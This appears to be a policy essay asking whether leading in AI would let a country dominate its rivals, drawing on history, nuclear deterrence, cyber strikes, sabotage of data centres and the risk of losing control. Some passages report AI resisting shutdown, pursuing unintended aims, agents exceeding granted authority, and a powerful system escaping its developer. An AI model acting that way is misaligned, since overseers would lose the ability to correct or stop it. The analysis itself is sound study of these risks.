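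Aircraft carriers require both money and organisational change. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. But its navy saw aircraft mainly as support for battleships, and the air force controlled naval aviation for most of the next two decades. By 1941 Japan and the United States were better than Britain at carrier warfare. The United States then built its navy around carriers and kept an enormous lead, since few other countries could afford large carriers and learn to operate them.

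Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). A common theory holds that a country rises by inventing and dominating the most important new industries. Ding thinks that what matters more is how widely a country uses general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, that can improve almost every industry. (He calls this spread within a country "diffusion", though it is closer to what we have been calling adoption.)

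One of his cases is the rise of the United States, which overtook Britain and moved far ahead between about 1870 and 1914. Germany was strong in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time, and by 1913 its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. If dominance in a new industry decided which country rose, Germany should have been well placed to become the leading economic power instead.

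Ding traces the American advantage to machine tools, which cut metal accurately enough to make interchangeable parts. American gunmakers had developed such methods earlier in the century, and makers of sewing machines, then bicycles and cars, adopted them. Each industry could use machines and skills from the last. Better metal cutting could therefore raise output in many industries, whereas a better dye mostly helped companies that made or used dyes.

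Thousands of ordinary factories needed people who could install and adapt the machines. The United States expanded practical engineering education, partly through the colleges that Congress had supported since 1862. Engineers also agreed on common standards for parts such as screws, so that one company could more easily use another's tools. Germany had excellent scientists, but Ding finds that the United States spread mechanical skills more widely. The benefits took decades to appear, which gave a country that had not invented everything itself time to pull ahead.

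Ding found similar patterns in Britain's earlier rise and in Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the late twentieth century, when Japan excelled at making electronics but was slower to use computers across its economy. But three cases can't settle the matter. The United States also had a huge market, plentiful resources and millions of immigrants, and their effects are hard to separate from those of engineering education.

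If AI follows this pattern, a country could gain more from using AI widely than from having the best AI model. Sytsma's model also allows for this. But Ding's mechanism depends on people slowly learning to use a new technology. It would matter less if AI could install itself and train its own users, or if a breakthrough gave the leader a weapon it needed to use only once.

### Companies that came first

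Business researchers can study far more first movers than historians of war can. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, describes three main ways a company can benefit from being early. It can patent the product or learn to make it more cheaply. It can take scarce resources, such as the best shop locations, before competitors do. It can also win customers who would later find it costly or annoying to switch.

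A later company has advantages too. It can copy the pioneer's research and hire workers the pioneer trained. It can wait to see which design customers prefer, and it has no old factories or habits to protect if the technology changes. Lieberman and Montgomery thought that skill and luck help determine whether a company gets the chance to move first. A pioneer may therefore succeed because it is good at business, and would perhaps have done well coming second.

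Many early studies found that pioneers kept large market shares for years. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis challenged this finding in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). The older studies often relied on databases of surviving companies and asked people at those companies whether they had been pioneers. This method left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt and could include successful latecomers that described themselves as the first.

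Golder and Tellis instead used reports from the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47 per cent of pioneers had failed, that the average pioneer's market share was only 10 per cent, and that pioneers still led in just 11 per cent of the categories. Companies that had become leaders early in a market's growth did much better, although they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. For example, Pampers was so successful that many people assume it was the first disposable nappy, but an earlier brand, Chux, had been on sale for decades.

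These results count against the idea that being first is enough for lasting success. They are weaker evidence about states, because courts protect companies from physical attack by competitors, and competition law can stop a market leader from buying every rival. A market leader can also be very profitable without any power over the companies it beat. If one AI developer gained the ability to disable the others, few lessons from markets such as nappies would apply.

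### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

The American monopoly, *Dreadnought* and British industrialisation did not give the leader dominance over its main rivals. But even if first movers achieved such dominance a quarter of the time, there would be about a 42 per cent chance of seeing none in three cases (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), and about a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in ten. A few failures are therefore enough to show that dominance isn't guaranteed, but not that it is rare.

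The calculation also treats the cases as a random sample, which they are not. Historians remember the bomb and the conquistadors because they were dramatic. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, suggests that people remember the nuclear race because a country either has the bomb or doesn't. Many other inventions spread without anyone keeping track of who was first. Someone can defend the dominance claim by choosing Mexico in 1519 or criticize it by choosing Berlin in 1948. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo described his own case for dominance as an argument by analogy and at best one argument among many.

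None of the earlier technologies could improve itself without people. Industrialisation came closest, because steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools made better machine tools. This feedback helped Britain grow, but rivals who acquired the machines could benefit too, and people still had to think of each improvement. Self-improving AI would remove that need, so this history would be a poor guide to how fast its owner could extend its lead over rivals.

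## Turning a technical lead into power over rivals

To dominate its rivals, a country with far better AI than anyone else's would have to turn that AI into power over them before they could stop it, and keep control of the AI throughout. Its most dangerous rivals also have nuclear weapons, which protect them even if they fall far behind in every other way.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. The political scientist James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI is unlikely to take this ability away from a state that arranges its forces well. A country with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, even while losing a conventional war. North Korea has a tiny economy, 7 per cent of the population of the United States and thousands fewer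 warheads, but the United States still can't safely invade it or make it stop developing weapons. A leading state a hundred times richer than its rival, as in some runs of Sytsma's model, would face the same problem.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger and more skilful side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A state that tried to dominate the world would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would probably accept a very high risk of nuclear war to stop it.

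The leader could escape this only by destroying or disabling nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or by stopping nearly all of them from reaching their targets. The table shows what a disarming attack would involve. It combines points from Fearon and an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy.

| Target | What the leader would have to do | How AI might help | How the rival could respond |
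|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Find and sink all of them | Detect faint wakes or changes in water temperature | Send out underwater drones that imitate submarines |
| Mobile missiles | Locate every launcher as it moves around | Combine images and other sensor data quickly | Add decoys and choose routes at random |
| Bombers and stored bombs | Hit aircraft on the ground and in the air, and find buried stores | Search more data for signs of activity | Keep some aircraft flying and use more hiding places |
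| Command systems | Block launch orders until the weapons are gone | Find and exploit software flaws | Disconnect the systems and use codes printed on paper |

Everything would have to work almost perfectly the first time. The next table shows the chance of destroying every target, assuming each attack is equally likely to succeed and failures are independent.

| Number of targets | Each attack succeeds 95% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
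|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Almost none | 5% | 74% |

Even if each strike had a 99 per cent chance of success, an attack on 100 targets would usually leave at least one intact if failures were independent, and a single missile submarine can destroy many cities. But failures would be related. A new sensor might expose every submarine at once, or an unnoticed fault in it might hide them all. The leading country's government would have to rely on an estimate of success that it couldn't check, because nobody can rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could make that estimate reliable.

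Attacking the rival's command systems wouldn't avoid the problem. Fearon thinks the rival could eventually repair them, so the leading country would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. The American nuclear command network alone has more than 250 systems, according to the Modern War Institute essay. A government can also arrange to retaliate without an order from its leaders. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for doing this, and North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack on its command system would automatically set off a nuclear strike. Such arrangements make attacking a country's leaders less useful, but they also make accidental nuclear war more likely.

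A rival could also respond to a near-perfect missile defence by firing more missiles, adding decoys, or using hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. Or it could avoid the defence completely, so the defender would have to block every other way of delivering a bomb as well. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might even smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

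### Better searching and better hiding

Some people, including Aschenbrenner, think AI could overcome these difficulties by exposing submarines and stopping missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list similar "superweapons", along with a system that pinpoints every mobile launcher. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

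But AI also helps the side that is hiding. Russia and Ukraine have used large numbers of decoys that look like real weapons to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and AI could make such tricks more convincing. It could also insert fake images into a satellite's data or imitate a commanding officer's voice. The Modern War Institute essay therefore predicts a faster version of the old contest between hiding and finding, in which leads may be short and hard to recognise. A RAND study of future warfare similarly advised the United States not to plan as if AI would give it an unassailable first-mover advantage, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

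Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, goes further, arguing that combining data from many sensors to track every weapon may be too hard for any computer, because the rival can keep adding decoys and the searcher never has enough information. If Geist is right, part of the obstacle is mathematical, and a more intelligent program won't remove it.

None of these researchers could test such claims on a superintelligent system. Fearon admits that his argument fails if AI can control people's minds, since it could then turn a rival's officers or leaders against their own side. He reasonably objects that nobody can make policy for a technology that might do anything. But people have often been wrong about what later technology could do, so he may also be wrong about the limits of AI.

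The leader's advantage also depends on timing. One of Fearon's colleagues has suggested that a rival that learned its submarines were visible could move some of them into a large lake, out of reach of enemy ships, but many other countermeasures would take years. A sudden breakthrough might not give the rival that long, though the leader would also need time to build sensors, interceptors and missiles. The leader's advantage in speed would be greatest with a weapon made entirely of software.

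### Wonder weapons

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine that an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. A government with that model might find and exploit enough flaws in an enemy's networks to carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with cyberattacks.

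The victim in Mitre's example would lose its ability to retaliate by computer, but it would still have its missiles. Hendrycks and Schmidt's paper uses "subnuclear dominance" for a lead that would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence remained intact. A "strategic monopoly", unlike subnuclear dominance, is a decisive strategic advantage because it would also overcome nuclear deterrence and leave rivals at the leader's mercy.

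Subnuclear dominance is easier to imagine, because a government would be reluctant to start a nuclear war over a crippled power grid, especially if it couldn't prove who was responsible. Fearon accepts that AI might help a state seize territory that its opponent didn't consider vital. For example, China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. So even with nuclear deterrence, a country with an AI lead could win wars over places like Taiwan and force concessions on trade or technology, although its rivals could still resist demands that threatened their survival.

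Even a cyber strike might not go as planned. Attackers can't be sure that the flaws they have found will still be there when they strike, or that the enemy hasn't secretly broken into the attackers' systems. Fearon thinks this uncertainty would make any complicated military operation riskier to start if both sides had similar abilities. According to the RAND study of future warfare, AI is also likely to help defenders, who currently struggle to protect large networks quickly enough. But if only one side had the new AI, that side could repair its own flaws while exploiting its opponent's, and Fearon concedes that this could greatly strengthen its conventional forces for a while.

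Mitre listed a wonder weapon as one of five problems to plan for, but did not claim that one was likely. He cited Horowitz's work for the point that adoption usually matters more than invention.

### Where a lead fails to pay off

Governments might want things from AI other than military domination, and a lead can fail to produce even much more modest benefits. Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the necessary steps. A country has to develop better AI, put it to use, and gain an advantage over a particular opponent from it. It also needs a plan for turning that advantage into something it wants, such as profit or victory in a war, while the opponent tries to prevent it. Lohn calls such a plan a theory of victory.

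A country can win the AI race in the ordinary sense and gain little from it. Suppose its navy has the world's best AI program for finding submarines. The navy may not have enough aircraft to reach them, or the enemy may send out decoys or buy a program that is nearly as good a few months later. Even if the navy sinks every submarine, its country may still lose the war on land.

Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage and asks whether better AI would be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive for each. He expects some decisive cases, but thinks bottlenecks outside AI and adversaries' countermeasures will keep them few. A country's superiority in AI may also be too small and too brief to decide much. He says the United States has mainly relied on dominance as its theory of victory, along with denial, which means using measures such as export controls to stop opponents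 from reaching their goals. Countries could instead cooperate by sharing the production of AI and the wealth it brings.

The current American lead is small. In October, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a gap of a few months militarily almost meaningless, because armed forces take years to adopt AI. If the United States had a six-month lead but took three years to equip its forces with a new model, and China took two, China would have a comparable system in use six months before the United States.

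This argument, like Ding's, would be weaker if AI could install itself and train its own users, though even then it might have trouble speeding up shipyards or persuading rival parts of an army to cooperate. Fearon thinks AI's most important military effect may be to make one country's arms industry far more efficient than any other's, and that this will depend more on how well that country's government and companies work than on its AI.

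The economist Jason Furman asks how many people need the best model. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he compares AI to cars that keep getting faster. A racing driver cares whether a car can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but most people are happy with 100. Like Ding, he expects the economic benefits to depend mainly on how people use the technology. He also doubts that one AI company will take most of the market the way Facebook did in social networking. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, but someone can use Claude even if all her friends use ChatGPT.

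Furman makes an exception for cyber operations and military espionage, where the second-best system may not work at all. Success there depends on how a country's AI compares with its rival's, so he thinks American politicians are at least partly right that they can't ignore China when deciding how fast to go. He also thinks the argument is partly a convenient excuse for companies that don't want to slow down and officials who dislike regulation anyway.

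His optimism about the wider economy doesn't refute the dominance claim, because his exception covers the uses that matter most to that claim. But a country with the best hacking model may still gain only an occasional advantage from it, particularly if its rival is six months behind and has already repaired its most important systems.

### Stopping the leader in time

A rival that believed the leader was about to gain a decisive advantage could attack before that happened. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes how. The rival could hack or sabotage data centres, cut their power, bomb chip factories, or bribe or assassinate researchers. It could also try to steal the model. Guarding against all this would be expensive for the leader, and guarding only some of the targets might achieve little because the attacker could choose the others.

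A simple calculation shows when an attack would make sense. Suppose the rival thinks the leader has a chance p of gaining dominance if nobody interferes, and that an attack has a chance q of preventing it. If the leader's dominance would cost the rival L, and attacking would cost W, including any retaliation, the rival gains from attacking when

p × q × L > W.

If p = 0.4, q = 0.5, L = 100 and W = 10, the left side is 20 and the rival should attack. If the rival thinks the leader has only a 10 per cent chance of gaining dominance, the left side falls to 5 and the rival should not attack. The rival acts on its own beliefs, so an exaggerated claim about AI could cause a war even if Fearon is right that no AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Mueller also points out that China might see no reason to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive research, steal or copy the results,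 and try to use AI more effectively than they do.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that tries to build superintelligence endangers the others, because it could use the AI to threaten their survival or lose control of it and harm everyone. Its rivals therefore have good reason to disrupt the project, first covertly and then, if necessary, by physically attacking its data centres. If every state expects this, they think, none will try for a monopoly. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

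Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to make this less dangerous. States should tell each other in advance how they would respond to different provocations, build data centres far from cities, and let other states see enough of what happens inside them to avoid mistakes. One advantage is that rivals don't have to trust each other or sign a treaty. The plan could also protect a country that fell behind, which no plan for winning the race can do.

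Its weakness is that a rival has to know when to act. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior American officials refused to believe it. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there would probably be no comparable evidence when someone first builds a superintelligence. An AI system may also improve so gradually that nobody can say which training run produced a superintelligence. A rival might attack a harmless project, or wait until the new AI could help defend itself.

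*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, finds the threat itself unconvincing. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage would be cheaper but would probably delay the leader rather than stop it, and a leader that built superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent an attack. The essay concludes that MAIM wouldn't deter anyone from developing AI and would make a crisis more dangerous. Defenders of MAIM could answer that a few very large data centres matter more than the other targets, but that reply will weaken if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

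Sabotage might also make the AI more dangerous. According to the Modern War Institute essay, a flood of false data could damage the safeguards that keep an advanced system under human control. Its example is AI in nuclear command systems, but someone who secretly corrupted a rival's training data might cause the same problem.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a "Rideout" strategy of protecting the American AI industry and countering rivals' military AI. It is almost the opposite of MAIM, which works only if AI projects are easy to disrupt. Rideout is meant to keep the industry going after an attack, much as submarines and protected silos let each superpower survive a nuclear first strike. In the calculation above, spreading data centres out might reduce the chance of a successful attack from 0.5 to 0.2. The left side would then fall from 20 to 8, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile.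 If both countries could counter each other's weapons, losing the race would also be less damaging, so both would have less reason to hurry.

A country can build resilience without knowing when AGI will arrive or who will develop it first. But protecting data centres is expensive, and a rival might see the protection as preparation for a bid to dominate. Resilience also isn't meant to slow AI development, so it does little to reduce the risk that a developer will lose control of what it builds. Mueller's chapter suggests combining protection with reassurance, such as sharing some technology, so that a rival finds peace more attractive than an attack.

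### Winning the race and losing control

A leader that overcame all these obstacles might still not rule anyone, because it might not control its AI. Mitre told the senators that an AGI might pursue aims its designers never intended and resist being turned off. The Modern War Institute essay contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which have no intelligence of their own and which governments secure by controlling people. In 2026, AI agents from leading developers repeatedly exceeded the authority people had given them.

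Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They assume that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. These assumptions would lead a government to race, but they would also give the leader's rivals a strong reason to attack before it wins. A system powerful enough to overcome another state's armed forces may also be powerful enough to escape its developer, who has had little time to make it safe. If the developer does keep control, a few people at home will hold enormous power, which could destroy the democracy the race was meant to protect.

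Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and has reason to race only if it expects the other to race. This resembles the version of RAND's model in which hurrying is so dangerous that mutual caution becomes stable. They think a treaty could work if each side could verify that the other was complying.

The danger of war follows quite directly from their assumptions, since the prize that makes countries want to race also makes losing intolerable to them. The danger of losing control of the AI follows less directly, because developers can inspect their own system, train it and limit what it can do, while a foreign army can't. A specialised AI that tracked submarines might threaten nuclear deterrence without being able to make its own plans. But most people who expect AI to give one country dominance imagine something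 much more general and independent, such as Aschenbrenner's billions of automated scientists, which people would struggle to supervise.

Fearon makes a similar point about power at home. He thinks it would make little sense to race for AI that gave its owner godlike powers, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with it. He cites research on how AI could enable a coup. Generals planning a coup today need thousands of soldiers and officials to obey them, any of whom might refuse, but someone with a loyal AI workforce could act without them.

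Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), but they also doubt that winning would let a country dominate the losers completely. They think racing would increase the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed in time. They expect international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, to provide most of the benefits with much less risk.

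Together, the two papers weaken the case for racing. Coming second may be bearable if AI isn't powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival, and if it is that powerful, the race itself could cause a war or produce a system that nobody controls. Racing is easiest to defend for AI that would give a country a large military advantage without threatening its rivals' survival or escaping its control. But even then, a country that took some extra months for safety tests would probably still have time to recover.

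### The case for staying ahead

The best reply is that a country can't remove these dangers by stopping if its rival continues. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, which criticises talk of a race, quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that if America paused, its people might end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. Someone who thinks AI is both powerful and dangerous might want the most careful country to stay ahead, so that it has time to make its systems safe.

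Suppose a rushed project has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its AI and a careful one has a 5 per cent chance. If two countries are almost level and both rush and finish, the chance that at least one loses control is 36 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If the more cautious country drops out, its rival still has a 20 per cent chance of losing control. If the cautious country is a year ahead, it can spend six months on safety and still finish first. Its chance of losing control is then only 5 per cent, and it has six months to share what it has learned or persuade its rival to accept the same precautions.

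Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that extending the American lead would buy time to manage the risks and strengthen the United States in negotiations. They also recommend preparing to slow the riskiest research if automated AI development becomes dangerous, and working on ways to verify agreements between states that don't trust each other. Their position is more careful than the one often heard in Washington. According to the same critical article in Homeland Security News Wire, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't fully share its users' aims).

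Sarah Kreps offers another defence of speed in the same volume as Fearon's chapter. She thinks the period before AGI will be the most dangerous, because neither side will know how close the other is and each may fear the worst. A faster and more open race, she argues, could shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the next chapter that competition is already making developers cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which is hard to maintain when each side fears spies and saboteurs. A fast, secret race would shorten the period before AGI but make it more dangerous.

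Amodei also warns that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei doesn't explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination or how China would respond to an overwhelming American advantage. Even if a lead wouldn't bring domination, there is a case for staying ahead if a Chinese lead would be harmful or China would be less careful, though the United States would have to show that it was the more careful of the two.

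The reply supports some policies better than others. Protecting model weights from theft makes a lead last longer without making anyone hurry. Chip controls can also do this, although they may increase China's fear of losing. Scrapping safety tests helps least, because it gives up the precautions that the extra time was supposed to allow.
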